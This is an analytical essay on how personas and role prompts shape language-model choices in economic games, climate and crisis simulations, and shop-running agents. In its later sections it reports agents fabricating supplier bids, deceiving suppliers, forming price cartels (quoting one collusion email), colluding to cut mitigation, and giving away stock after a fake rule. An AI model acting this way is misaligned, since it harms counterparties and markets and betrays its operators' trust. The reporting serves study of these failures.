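After training, the self-interested model never cooperated with a player who had already cooperated, while the Kantian model did so 89% of the time. The Kantian model also responded to payoffs. Its rate fell to 32% in a game where mutual cooperation paid each player 45, but a cooperator facing a defector received 10 and the defector received 90. Those two payoffs average 50, so always cooperating would not be the best rule for everyone to follow.

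The models also learned habits that don't follow from their objectives. The self-interested model always cooperated as first mover, even though defecting had a higher expected payoff given its own stated expectations. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues suspect that cooperation was the right first move in too many of its training examples. In an ultimatum game where accepting an unequal offer paid 15 and refusing it paid 10, the same model never accepted.

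### Moral dilemmas and price competition

The team then tested the models on tasks outside their training. In the first, a self-driving car had to sacrifice either its passengers or a group of pedestrians. The original GPT-4o and both fine-tuned models always judged it moral to sacrifice one passenger to save ten pedestrians. They differed more in their willingness to buy the car that saved the most lives, measured on a scale from 0 to 100. The self-interested model scored 20 if it was travelling with a relative and 87.5 if it was with a coworker. The Kantian model scored about 66 and 67, and the original model about 66 and 71.

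Lu, Dhanda and colleagues interpret the self-interested model's answers as a response to its personal stakes. But the model is in the car both with a relative and with a coworker, and its objective gives no value to relatives. Pure self-interest should favor a car that protects its passengers in both cases, yet the model's willingness to buy one was 0 with a relative and about 1 with a coworker. The Kantian model's answers are hard to distinguish from the original model's.

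The second task was a duopoly, a market with two sellers. Each model set a price in each of 300 rounds. The Nash equilibrium price for a single round was 1.47, and a company owning both sellers would charge 1.93. One prompt emphasised long-run profit, and the other stated that undercutting a rival increases sales. The table gives average prices over the last 20 rounds of three runs, with each model playing a copy of itself.

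| Model | Long-run profit prompt | Competitive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Self-interested | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Kantian | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The Kantian formula counts only the seller's own profit and gives no weight to customers. A seller that asks what it would earn if both charged the same price has a reason to charge more. For two Kantian sellers in a single round, the formula gives a price of about 1.71, compared with 1.47 for self-interested sellers. Under both prompts, however, the fine-tuned Kantian models charged less than the self-interested ones. The team considers these low prices, which look public-spirited, consistent with the Kantian objective, but training changed the models' behaviour in the new task without making them apply the objective there.

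### What prompting, steering and fine-tuning show about cause

A controlled change of prompt shows that the wording changed the model's choices, but not which internal signals carried the effect. The effect also lasts only while the text remains in the conversation. Steering shows that a particular change in those signals is enough to alter a choice, but a persona prompt might produce the same choice through different signals. Patching reduces this uncertainty by using signals that a persona produced. Steering and patching both leave the weights unchanged, so the model returns to its earlier behaviour when the intervention ends.

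Fine-tuning has the most lasting effect, but it is the least useful for understanding how an ordinary persona prompt works. It shows that a model can learn a tendency from examples, but not that the original model already had a similar tendency that a persona prompt could activate.

A model's prompt still affects its choices after fine-tuning. In the duopoly, changing the prompt moved average prices by 0.20 to 0.31, while fine-tuning moved them by at most 0.20 with the prompt held fixed. In trust games, the self-interested model returned money 55% of the time with its usual identity wording and 9% without it. This difference is large, although Lu, Dhanda and colleagues describe the influence of identity wording as limited.

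### How a persona might act in the policy game

A persona in Manoranjan and Gaikwad's game might raise the value the model assigns to clean production, change its predictions about the other three players, or reduce the influence of the payoff table. Sun and Zhang's vectors suggest that the first two effects could involve partly separate signals. However, that evidence comes from one small model and from traits such as altruism, which point to a choice more directly than an occupation does.

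The wording of the actions could also affect the choices. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma without personas. Three larger models cooperated in 89% to 100% of rounds when the actions were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", but in only 36% to 52% when the same actions, with the same payoffs, were called "Circle" and "Square". The environmental wording of the policy game could have a similar effect.

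Finding a direction that controls the choice would not settle the question either. In Llama-3-8B, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found one that could move the probability of cooperation from 0 to 92.5%. When they repeated the extraction with new examples, they got an almost unrelated direction that had little effect in the same test. The original direction also gave some control in a stag hunt but none in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins what the other loses.

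A direct test would record a model's activations in the policy game, once when prompted as an activist and once as a numbered player, with the same story and payoffs. The experimenter would then rerun the activist prompt, replacing a few features at a time with their values from the numbered-player run. If replacing one small set restored the numbered player's choice and replacing random sets of the same size did not, those features would carry at least part of the persona's effect. Repeating the test with neutral action names would show whether the features depend on environmental wording, and varying the payoff gap would show whether a large enough gain from polluting can outweigh their effect.

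## Simulated companies, governments and NGOs compared with people

A model that gives up points to stay in character plays the game suboptimally, but it may still simulate a person well. Researchers who simulate a climate negotiation want the model playing a factory owner to behave as factory owners do, and factory owners may not maximise payoffs either. If real factory owners choose clean production in 30% of the cases where polluting pays more, a simulated owner that never does so is inaccurate, even though it plays the equilibrium. Judging a simulation requires a record of what people did in the same situation. Calculating the best possible play also helps, because a model can depart from it in ways that people don't.

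### Reminding bankers of their profession

Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, tested whether a job changes its holder's choices. They randomly divided 128 employees of a large international bank into two groups. One group answered seven questions about their work, such as which bank employed them, while the other answered seven about unrelated matters, such as how much television they watched. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. Each winning toss was worth about $20, and participants knew in advance which side would win. They received the money only if their total at least matched that of a randomly chosen participant in an earlier pilot, a rule meant to mimic the competition in banking.

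Nobody could check the reports, so someone who cared only about money would have claimed nearly every toss as a win, with or without the reminder. Honest reports would average 50% wins. The employees who had answered the unrelated questions reported 51.6%. Those who had answered questions about their work reported 58.2%, which implies that they reported about 16% of their losing tosses as wins. Questions about work had no significant effect on 133 employees in other industries. Questions about banks had no significant effect on 222 students either, so it is unlikely that merely thinking about money made the bankers dishonest.

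Both groups of bankers faced the same payoffs, so the difference came from reminding one group of its role. The reminder moved those bankers towards maximising their payoffs, whereas an activist persona would usually move a model away from doing so. Even in people, then, following a role does not always conflict with maximising payoffs.

In *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) repeated the experiment with 148 employees of a bank in the Middle East and 620 employees of a bank in Asia, according to the news site Inverse. Some cheated after the reminder, but too few to make the group's dishonesty statistically significant. The sample may have been unusual, though, because a bank with a dishonest culture has an obvious reason to refuse to take part. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*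 reports that the team approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, and that only two commercial banks agreed to participate.

Rahwan and Fasolo conclude that banking culture varies between institutions and jurisdictions. This is compatible with the first experiment, since Cohn and colleagues had said their results didn't establish a dishonest culture in banking generally. The variation is a problem for anyone who writes "You are a banker" in a prompt, because the prompt doesn't specify which bankers the model should resemble.

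Cohn and colleagues also measured the stereotype by asking members of the public what share of wins bankers would report. The average guess was 64%, and people expected more cheating from bankers than from prison inmates. The guess was too high even for the bankers who had just answered questions about their work. A model that learned about bankers from what the public writes could also overestimate how much they cheat.

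### A climate-finance game with three benchmarks

*InvestESG* (Hou, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) is a simulated economy in which companies decide how much to spend on limiting climate change. ESG stands for "environmental, social and governance", and a company's ESG score is meant to show investors how sustainable it is. *Evaluating LLM Agents as Human Simulators in Climate Social Dilemmas* (2026) used two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, to make the companies' and investors' decisions.

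Three companies and five investors play ten rounds, each standing for a decade. In every round, each company's capital grows by 260%, but a climate event may destroy part of it. A company can spend some of its capital on mitigation, which makes future events less likely for everyone and raises its own ESG score. Investors then choose which companies to fund. The prompt tells each investor to maximise

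utility = profit rate + (ESG preference × average ESG score of its portfolio)

As in the lake game, a company pays the whole cost of its mitigation but shares the benefit with its rivals. Here, however, investors may reward the company for spending on mitigation.

The researchers measured total spending on mitigation and the probability of a disaster in the final year. They compared the models with three benchmarks:

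- Profit-driven learning agents, which learn by trial and error to maximise their own long-term rewards.
- A central planner, a single learning agent that controls all the companies' capital and maximises their combined profit.
- Three people, who played the companies in a single game.

Both models spent far more on mitigation than the learning agents, and more than the planner. Spending more than a selfish company would could be sensible cooperation, but spending more than the planner should reduce the companies' combined profit if the planner found the best policy. The extra spending may still be worthwhile for society, because the planner's objective leaves out the harm a disaster would do to people outside the companies.

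Poor arithmetic may explain part of the excess spending. When the researchers added a table of costs and benefits to the prompt, both models spent less, though still more than the planner. In the sample table, spending 1% of capital ($0.17 trillion) prevents $0.01 trillion in losses, and spending 20% ($3.34 trillion) prevents $0.18 trillion. But these benefits cover only one period and leave out money from investors. The prompt also includes an instruction to attend to negative figures, so the table may have discouraged mitigation as well as helped with the arithmetic.

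The researchers then removed the climate language, calling mitigation "Option1" and describing climate events as random events. The models again spent less than under the original prompt but more than the planner, and the researchers suggest that part of the original excess came from values the models had absorbed in training. However, the neutral prompt also changed the role of each company's model from "Chief Sustainability Officer" to "decision-maker", so either change could have caused the drop. Keeping the climate language and making the model a chief financial officer would separate the two effects.

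The three people also spent more than the planner, and the researchers conclude that the models resemble people more than the learning agents do. They call the human study preliminary, and one game with three players can't show how people usually behave. The players were well-educated people from the United States and China who weren't required to have run a company. Their investors also behaved differently, because the researchers replayed investments from a game played entirely by models. The human company with the highest ESG score received whatever the top company had received in the recorded round, whether its player had outspent the others narrowly or by a wide margin.

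Mitigation fell sharply when the companies could negotiate. In one exchange, a company proposed that all of them spend nothing, to restore "sector unity for maximum profit". The prompt still called the models sustainability officers, so that title wasn't enough to keep spending high. The researchers attribute the drop to companies treating mitigation as a cost of attracting investors, which they can all avoid if they agree to keep their scores low. The human players couldn't talk to each other, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have colluded too.

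In a final test, the researchers gave ten simulated investors different motives, in proportions taken from a survey of more than 2,000 customers of the fund manager Vanguard. In the survey, 48% saw no reason to invest in ESG and 24% had ethical reasons. The simulated investors with no interest in ESG held the lowest-scoring portfolios, and those with ethical motives held some of the highest-scoring. Only the group with no interest differed significantly from the others. The order matches that of real investors, but this is weak evidence of realism because the prompt told that group that they had no interest in ESG.

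The companies' response is more informative, because no prompt specified how they should react to these investors. They spent less on mitigation than when the investors had no assigned motives, and GPT-4.1's companies spent even less than the learning agents. Much of the companies' earlier high spending apparently depended on the investors they faced.

### Companies, agencies and the Red Cross in a wildfire

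*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) had a larger human benchmark. It used four crisis exercises from courses at US universities, where each group of MBA students represented a country or organisation. Three exercises covered the Middle East, the Arctic, and tensions between the US, China and Taiwan. The fourth covered a wildfire in the United States. Its actors were Amazon, the American Red Cross, a state power utility, the federal agencies for emergency management and for weather and oceans, and Google and Microsoft, which were combined into a single actor.

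In each round, a group of students chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. Six models received the same briefings and menus. The table shows how often each model chose the same action as the students.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
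| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Random choices from menus of this size would match the students' choices between 17% and 33% of the time. The best models clearly did better than that in the first round, but no model exceeded 33% in the second. The highest agreement a model could reach is also unclear, since two groups of students playing the same country might often disagree.

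Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people agreed less in the second round because they start from similar rules of thumb and then adapt differently as a crisis develops. Another possible explanation is that the wildfire exercise, which had the highest agreement of the four, lasted only one round. Its six actors, with three decisions each, would account for the difference between the 63 decisions in the first round and the 45 in the second. ChatGPT matched the students on 29 decisions in the first round. If 13 of those were in the wildfire exercise, it matched 16 of the other 45, almost the same as its 15 matches in the second round. The loss of the wildfire exercise can't explain all of Mistral's decline. Mistral had 30 matches in the first round, so even if it matched all 18 wildfire decisions, it matched 12 of the other 45, compared with 7 in the second round.

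The other explanation is that the students discussed the results of the first round before making their next choices, whereas the published prompt calls for both rounds in a single answer. A model that answered this way had to choose its second move without seeing the results of its first.

High agreement in the wildfire case is encouraging for simulations that mix companies, NGOs and governments, but it is weak evidence about personas. The prompt made the model an experienced geopolitical analyst who decided for every actor, so no model played only the Red Cross or Amazon. Because the actors in a disaster also share an interest in helping, a generally cooperative model could match the students without distinguishing between a company and a charity. The models' explanations fit this possibility, since they emphasised stability and coordination and seldom used adversarial arguments, even in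 the exercises about rival powers. Solopova and colleagues warn that this shared tendency may limit how well models can represent actors who think mainly in terms of power.

### Executives, lobbyists and farmers

In some simulations, the designer writes an actor's likely bias into its role. In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026), five models acted as the chief executive of an invented company and moved money between its businesses. They received advice from four executives, each with private information. The role descriptions list "excessive conservatism" as a risk for the chief financial officer and a "growth-at-all-costs mentality" as one for the chief marketing officer. If the financial officer advises caution, this shows only that the model followed the description.

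The chief executive's choices are less predetermined. In one scenario, the company was short of cash, and the marketing officer wanted to move 20% to 25% of its resources while the financial officer warned against a large shift. Claude 3.5 Haiku moved 21%, mainly because of the marketing officer's argument, whereas Gemma and GPT-OSS moved 14% and 12%. Dai and colleagues call this error "single-advisor capture". A role can therefore influence a decision made by a model with a different role. Across the 13 scenarios, however, the most common failure was to move too little money. Dai and colleagues' scoring rules define what counts as too little, and they have not yet compared the models with real executives or business students.

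In their current version, one model also simulates all four advisers and makes the final decision in a single pass. The advisers' disagreements therefore reflect how one model portrays disagreement among executives. Using separate models might produce different arguments, though they would still be based on the designer's descriptions.

*Simulating multiple human perspectives in socio-ecological systems using large language models* (Zeng, Brown and colleagues, 2025) had two language models play lobbyists with opposing goals. An environmental NGO argued for conservation, and an association of farmers and other land users argued for meat production. A third model played the government institution that divided the budget between them, and a person played the researcher who advised it. In the last phase, the person recommended giving agriculture 70% of the budget. The NGO objected that at least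 half should go to conservation, and the institution gave agriculture 45%.

Zeng and colleagues see a resemblance to real policymaking, where governments often dilute technical advice to satisfy competing interests. The person, who had first watched a run without intervening, found that the models argued plausibly for their own interests but did not yet trade one thing for another, whereas a real farmers' association might accept a protected area in return for a subsidy. But this was one person's impression of a demonstration, and plausibility is a weak test. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that no established method exists for evaluating how well a model imitates a particular role, and suggest developing one with the stakeholders.

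Shi, Frantz and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-augmented Empirical Game Theoretic Simulation for Social-Ecological Systems*, compared role prompts with changes to the payoffs. They simulated nine farming households along the Amu Darya, a river in Central Asia, for 100 years. Upstream households take water first, leaving less for farms and fish downstream. Three models played farmers who were altruistic, balanced or purely self-interested. The poorest household ended in debt in every case, even with altruistic farmers. When Shi and colleagues taxed water use according to the harm it caused others, every household ended with a budget above 4,000.

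They conclude that prompts are less effective than payoffs at producing sustainable behaviour. But in the taxed version, a conventional program calculated the farmers' equilibrium choices, so the comparison changes both the decision-maker and the incentive. Language models might have responded to the tax less reliably than the program did. The result does show that altruism isn't enough to manage a river, because a farmer also needs to work out how much water the households downstream will have left.

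### Realistic roles or the designer's stereotypes?

One argument for role-following agents is that people don't simply maximise profit like textbook players. The bankers in the first experiment left more than 40% of the available money unclaimed, although nobody could have caught them lying. How much they claimed also depended on which part of their identity they had just been thinking about. A simulation in which every actor maximises profit would miss both effects. Personas are a simple way to include them, and the Vanguard survey shows that a designer can base the mix of personas on data.

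Critics can reply that departing from the equilibrium doesn't make an agent realistic, because there are many ways to depart from it. A simulated activist who never compromises and one who compromises too easily may both fail to maximise payoffs without resembling a real activist. When a prompt states that an NGO prioritises conservation, the NGO's speeches in favour of conservation follow from the prompt and aren't a finding. The same applies to the policy game's personas, whose descriptions include what each character likes and fears.

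In older simulations, a programmer who writes rules for a simulated farmer also makes assumptions about what farmers want, but readers can inspect those rules. A persona adds whatever the model associates with the word "farmer", and nobody has written those associations down. A stereotype can be partly right. The public correctly expected the bankers in the first study to cheat after being reminded of their work, but overestimated how much. The same guess would have been less accurate for the two banks in the replication.

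The models may also fail in a way that neither side of this argument describes. Solopova and colleagues' models gave cooperative reasons for almost everyone, and Dai and colleagues' simulated chief executives were often too cautious. These habits look more like one careful assistant playing every part than like stereotypes of particular occupations. In such a simulation, an industrialist and an activist might disagree in their speeches but both be reluctant to take risks or provoke conflict, unlike their real counterparts.

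On present evidence, a model given a persona usually adopts the priorities stated in the persona's description. There is much less reason to trust how much weight it gives those priorities or how it trades them off against money, and these often determine what a simulated policy achieves.

### Data that would decide

Matching people's average behaviour is too easy a test for a simulation. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* compared nine open models with people in a prisoner's dilemma played across a network. The model selected for closer study reproduced the early fall and later stabilisation of human cooperation, but it matched people less closely at finer levels of behaviour. A simulation can also describe a population well and still mispredict how it will react to a policy. Li and Ji (2026) examined this problem in *When simulations look right but causal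 effects go wrong*, using three models, 11 psychological interventions on climate change and data from 59,508 participants.

A better test would recruit people who hold the simulated jobs, such as industrial managers and NGO staff, and have them play the models' game for real money. As in the bankers' experiment, half would first answer questions about their work. The difference between the two halves would show how much thinking about the job changes people's choices, and the experimenter could compare it with the effect of adding the persona to a model. The comparison would be imperfect because the questions remind people of an identity they already have, whereas a persona gives the model one.

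The experimenter would also ask members of the public to guess how each occupation plays. Suppose industrial managers pollute in 60% of games, the public guesses 85%, and a model with an industrialist persona pollutes in 82%. The model would then be reproducing the stereotype. If it polluted in 62% of games, the persona would look realistic, at least at those payoffs.

Repeating the game with different payoffs would test whether the resemblance holds when incentives change. If a tax on pollution cut the managers' rate from 60% to 20% but the model's only from 62% to 55%, the model would be a poor guide to the tax's effect, even though the rates were close before. The model could also match the managers' overall rate without reflecting how they differ from one another. Some managers may always pollute and others never, whereas a model given the same short persona in every run may pollute in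 60 of every 100 runs without representing either group.

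## Role prompts in deployed systems

Companies also give models roles in working products, but without randomly assigning personas and payoffs. Most of the public evidence comes from tests of commercial models and from small businesses that AI companies have let their models run. This evidence shows how some models behaved in a role, but rarely whether the role caused the behavior.

### Where a product's roles come from

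Several layers of text can add to a model's default assistant character. The model's developer may write a system prompt, and a business that builds a product on the model adds its own, for example to make it recommend healthy recipes. Users may add a profile of their interests and values, and a memory function can carry details about them into later conversations. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position is Power* that each party usually sees only the text it wrote. Microsoft even suggested that businesses using its Azure OpenAI Service give the model a system prompt with an instruction not to reveal its rules.

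Some products let users choose roles from a menu. Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026), in *Who Does What?*, describe duck.ai, a DuckDuckGo chat service whose settings let people pick a role for the model, such as editor or teacher, and one for themselves, such as parent or programmer. Chappidi and colleagues note that services generally offer such settings without evaluating their effects. The user's role may matter as much as the model's, since some models shift their answers towards a user's stated job.

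In a team of agents, one model's role also shapes the instructions another model receives. For example, Anthropic had one agent run a shop and a second agent, in the role of chief executive, set its sales targets.

OpenAI ranks instructions by source, but the ranking doesn't specify how far a role may affect an agent's decisions. If a business calls its purchasing agent a sustainability manager and the agent buys recycled boxes even though they cost more, the agent hasn't broken any higher-ranking rule.

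### The same fact in the system prompt and in the user's message

Neumann and colleagues tested whether it matters if information about a user appears in the system prompt or in the user's message. They used six models from 2024, a larger and a smaller one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They wrote 50 descriptions of people, based on categories that European data protection law specially protects, such as religion, health and political opinion. In one condition, the system prompt included the description of the user. In the other, the user's message began "I am" followed by the description, and the system prompt mentioned only a helpful assistant.

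Each model then wrote about each of the 50 groups for each of the 50 audiences, which makes 2,500 texts per condition. A separate program scored how negative each text was. For each group j, Neumann and colleagues took the range of scores across the audiences i:

Bⱼ = maxᵢ sᵢⱼ − minᵢ sᵢⱼ

If the text about centrists has a lowest score of 0.2 for one audience and a highest score of 0.7 for another, B is 0.5. A model's bias in a condition is the average of B over all 50 groups. The table gives the bias with the audience in the system prompt minus the bias with the audience in the user's message.

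| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o) | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.062 | 0.197 |

In five of the six models, the descriptions varied more with the audience when the system prompt named it than when the user did. Neumann and colleagues report the effect for all six, but GPT-4o mini showed practically none. When the system prompt named a nationalist audience, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists often "lack the courage and conviction" to stand up for the nation, but when the user claimed to be a nationalist, it wrote neutrally that centrists draw on both liberal and conservative ideas.

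A second experiment used 40 scenarios in which the model ranked four cases by priority, such as patients waiting for an organ. The user's identity had no bearing on the cases. To compare two rankings, Neumann and colleagues used Kendall's τ. With four cases there are six pairs, so without ties

τ = (C − D) / 6

where C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the patients A, C, B, D when the system prompt described the user as Black, and A, B, C, D when the user's message did. Only B and C changed places, so τ is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. In every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, an identity in the system prompt moved the rankings further from those given without any identity than the same identity in the user's message did.

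However, the two conditions differ in wording as well as position. The system prompt also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message did not. A model that followed this instruction would slant its answers towards the audience wherever the instruction appeared. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of system prompt affects answers more than a user's plain self-description does, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from position. Putting the whole instruction in the user's message would measure the effect of position alone.

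Some models, especially the smaller ones, also treated the description of the user as a description of themselves and began answers with phrases such as "As someone living with a chronic condition". A business that describes its customers to a model may therefore give the model a persona by accident.

### Agents that ran shops

The best-documented agents with jobs run shops. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Anthropic's partner was Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company. The system prompt began "You are the owner of a vending machine" and gave the model the task of generating profits, so the role and the payoffs favored the same choices.

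The agent often followed neither. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discount codes to customers who pressed for them and gave some items away. Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to grant requests. If so, the model's default character outweighed the assigned one. But the agent also quoted prices without looking up its costs, so carelessness may explain some of the losses.

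Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the company used newer models, better tools and revised instructions in the next phase. It also added a chief executive called Seymour Cash to put pressure on the shopkeeper. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It refused more than 100 requests for leniency towards customers and approved about eight times as many. Cash wrote like a demanding executive, with orders such as "No pricing under 50% margin", but still made many decisions as an obliging assistant would.

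Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite its chief executive, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared its weaknesses. One of the most effective changes was a procedure that made the agent check prices and delivery times before answering customers. The case can't isolate the effect of the executive role because the models, tools, instructions and roles all changed, and staff grew tired of asking for deals.

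Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tested the agents too. According to Futurism's *King Claudius*, the shopkeeper had instructions to generate profits, and the team ended the trial after three weeks. FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025) quotes the newspaper's account of one exchange, in which a journalist cited an obviously fake company rule to demand that the agent stop charging, and the agent cut every price to zero. The agent may have put compliance above profit, or it may have been easy to fool.

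In simulations, newer models have erred in the opposite direction. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500, a vending machine and one simulated year. The system prompt names it Charles Paxton, an AI agent that manages a vending machine business, and says it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, a record at the time, while fabricating supplier bids, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that none of the three models colluded on prices but all deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol, for example, kept goods it hadn't paid for.

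Collusion varies between models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 formed fewer price cartels than its predecessors and also performed worse. The company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in its internal business simulations, Opus 4.8 formed cartels in 4 of 12 runs and Claude Fable 5 in 9 of 12. Such a cartel can start with an email like one in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), in which Claude Opus 4.6, under the name Charlie Downs, asked a rival operator to agree on $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, to keep margins "healthy for everyone".

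Vending-Bench 2 gives many models the same role and goal, so comparing their behaviour shows how the models differ but can't show how the role affects them. Lying to a supplier serves the profit goal, but it also fits the stereotype of a ruthless trader. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could tell the same model that it manages a hospital charity's vending machine and leave the sentence about the bank balance unchanged. If the model lied less often, the commercial role would be part of the cause of the lying.

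*CoffeeBench* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison, but it varies a rival's model instead of an agent's role. Six agents play two coffee farmers, two roasters and two retailers, each trying to maximise its own income. The experimenters gave both roasters the same revenue target and changed which model played the rival roaster. Whether misconduct occurred depended partly on that model. None of these tests changes an agent's role while holding everything else fixed.

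Models that run real businesses are also limited by their skill. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each started five online businesses to make a profit, and all 15 businesses lost money. OpenAI's five lost the least, $89 on average, but sold nothing. Anthropic's five made 11 sales and lost about $203 on average. An agent that does almost nothing can therefore look like the best manager if profit is the only measure.

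Poor memory can also look like a personality trait. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that an agent called Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of a policy it had written and forgotten. Before the reminder, an observer might have taken Luna for a lenient manager.

### Checking a purchasing agent

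A business can make the missing comparison by testing a single decision. Suppose a food company's agent orders 10,000 boxes at a time, and its system prompt calls it a sustainability manager. Ordinary boxes cost $10,000 per order and recycled ones cost $11,200. The prompt tells the agent to choose the boxes with the lowest total cost that meet the company's specification, and both types meet it. A tester runs each version of the prompt 100 times and gets these results, which are invented for the example.

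| Version of the prompt | Runs that chose recycled boxes |
|---|---|
| Original: sustainability manager | 70 |
| Role swapped for a cost controller | 10 |
| Role removed | 25 |
| Prices reversed, sustainability manager | 98 |
| Prices reversed, cost controller | 94 |
| Role reworded with the same meaning | 66 |
| Prices reworded as $1.00 and $1.12 per box | 85 |

Swapping the role changes the choice in 60 runs out of 100, so the job title affects purchases. Without a role, the agent still sometimes chooses recycled boxes, so it either has some preference for them or sometimes misapplies the instruction. The original agent spends an average of 0.70 × $1,200 = $840 per order on the more expensive boxes, compared with $300 without a role, so the title costs the company an average of $540 per order.

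When the prices are reversed, the cost controller usually buys recycled boxes, so it is responding to price rather than rejecting recycled boxes outright. The sustainability manager's 98 is less informative because the recycled boxes now both suit its role and are cheaper. To find out how large a premium the title would make the agent pay, the tester would need to try several price gaps, as in the research design for identifying a weigher.

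Rewording the role makes a difference of 4 runs, which could easily be chance, since the standard error is about 6.6. Rewording the prices makes a difference of 15 runs, more than twice its standard error. The agent apparently gives less weight to 12 cents a box than to $1,200 an order, although they are the same amount. Stating the total in the prompt might reduce the cost without changing the role.

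The two prompts in the duopoly showed that the wording of a goal needs its own test. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a study with a similar pair of prompts. The agents that charged more already understood that lower prices can increase sales, so the other prompt didn't lower prices simply by teaching economics. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a plain instruction to maximise profit produced an average price of 1.67. Stating the same goal as a symbolic maths problem produced 2.83, which was far above the monopoly price of 1.93 and earned less than ordinary competition would have.

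The tester should keep the role in the system prompt if the product has it there, because Neumann and colleagues' results suggest that a persona typed into the chat window may have a different effect. Suppliers' replies should follow a script, since a different counterparty can change the agent's conduct. Any other pressure in the prompt must also stay the same. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), for instance, added a "message from the CEO" that threatened to decommission selling agents if they didn't maintain healthy margins. A tester who added such a message along with the cost controller's title might attribute the threat's effect to the title.

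The record should include the model version, the full prompt, messages to suppliers and every action that costs money. A tester who counted only Seymour Cash's discounts would have judged the role a success and missed the refunds. *Emergent Misaligned Communication* compares agents' emails with logged facts, such as prices and inventory, and with the reasoning written just before each email. This can reveal planned lies, though an agent's purchases are still better evidence than its explanations.

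If the company is happy to pay more for recycled boxes, it should state the largest premium it will accept instead of letting the job title affect the amount. If it isn't, it should remove the title and run the test again, because in this example a quarter of the orders would still go to the more expensive supplier.

### Disclosing personas in policy simulations

In a policy simulation, the people who rely on the result often didn't write the prompts. A ministry may read that simulated manufacturers accepted a pollution rule but not know whether they did so because of the incentives or because their personas included a fear of scandal. For this reason, Manoranjan and Gaikwad call the choice of persona a governance decision, and they want audits to cover both the personas and how payoffs are presented. Disclosing the prompts would let a critic rerun the simulation with a different manufacturer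 persona.

A persona's wording can be a poor guide to its effect. In Han and colleagues' study, several models cooperated less when told "You are cooperative" than when told "You are selfish". A useful disclosure would therefore include the persona, the payoffs, the model version and the results of swapping and removing each role.

Even then, the simulation's designer may not know everything that shaped the answers. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses a statement in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable that the system would silently degrade the model's behaviour, possibly by modifying the prompt, if a classifier detected that someone was using it to develop frontier language models. The measure shows that a developer can change text its customers can't see, though it wasn't aimed at policy simulations. Designers can at least save their outputs and record when they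 ran the model.

One objection is cost. The purchasing test needs only 700 short runs, but a model produces 60 to 100 million tokens in one run of Vending-Bench 2. Running seven versions five times each would require 2.1 to 3.5 billion tokens, which would cost $21,000 to $35,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million. A designer could save money by testing the few decisions on which the policy conclusion depends, and repeating the full simulation only for roles that change them. But short tests can miss effects that build up over time, so the objection partly holds for long simulations.

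Trade secrecy is a harder objection to answer, because a consultancy may have spent months interviewing factory owners to write its personas, and competitors could copy them from a published report. But a persona in a policy simulation is an assumption, like the growth rate in a budget forecast, and a government that relies on the simulation needs to be able to question it. The consultancy could show the full prompts to an independent auditor in confidence and publish a summary of each role with the swap and removal results. Outsiders would then learn how much the conclusion depends on the personas, although they would have to trust the auditor that the summaries are fair.
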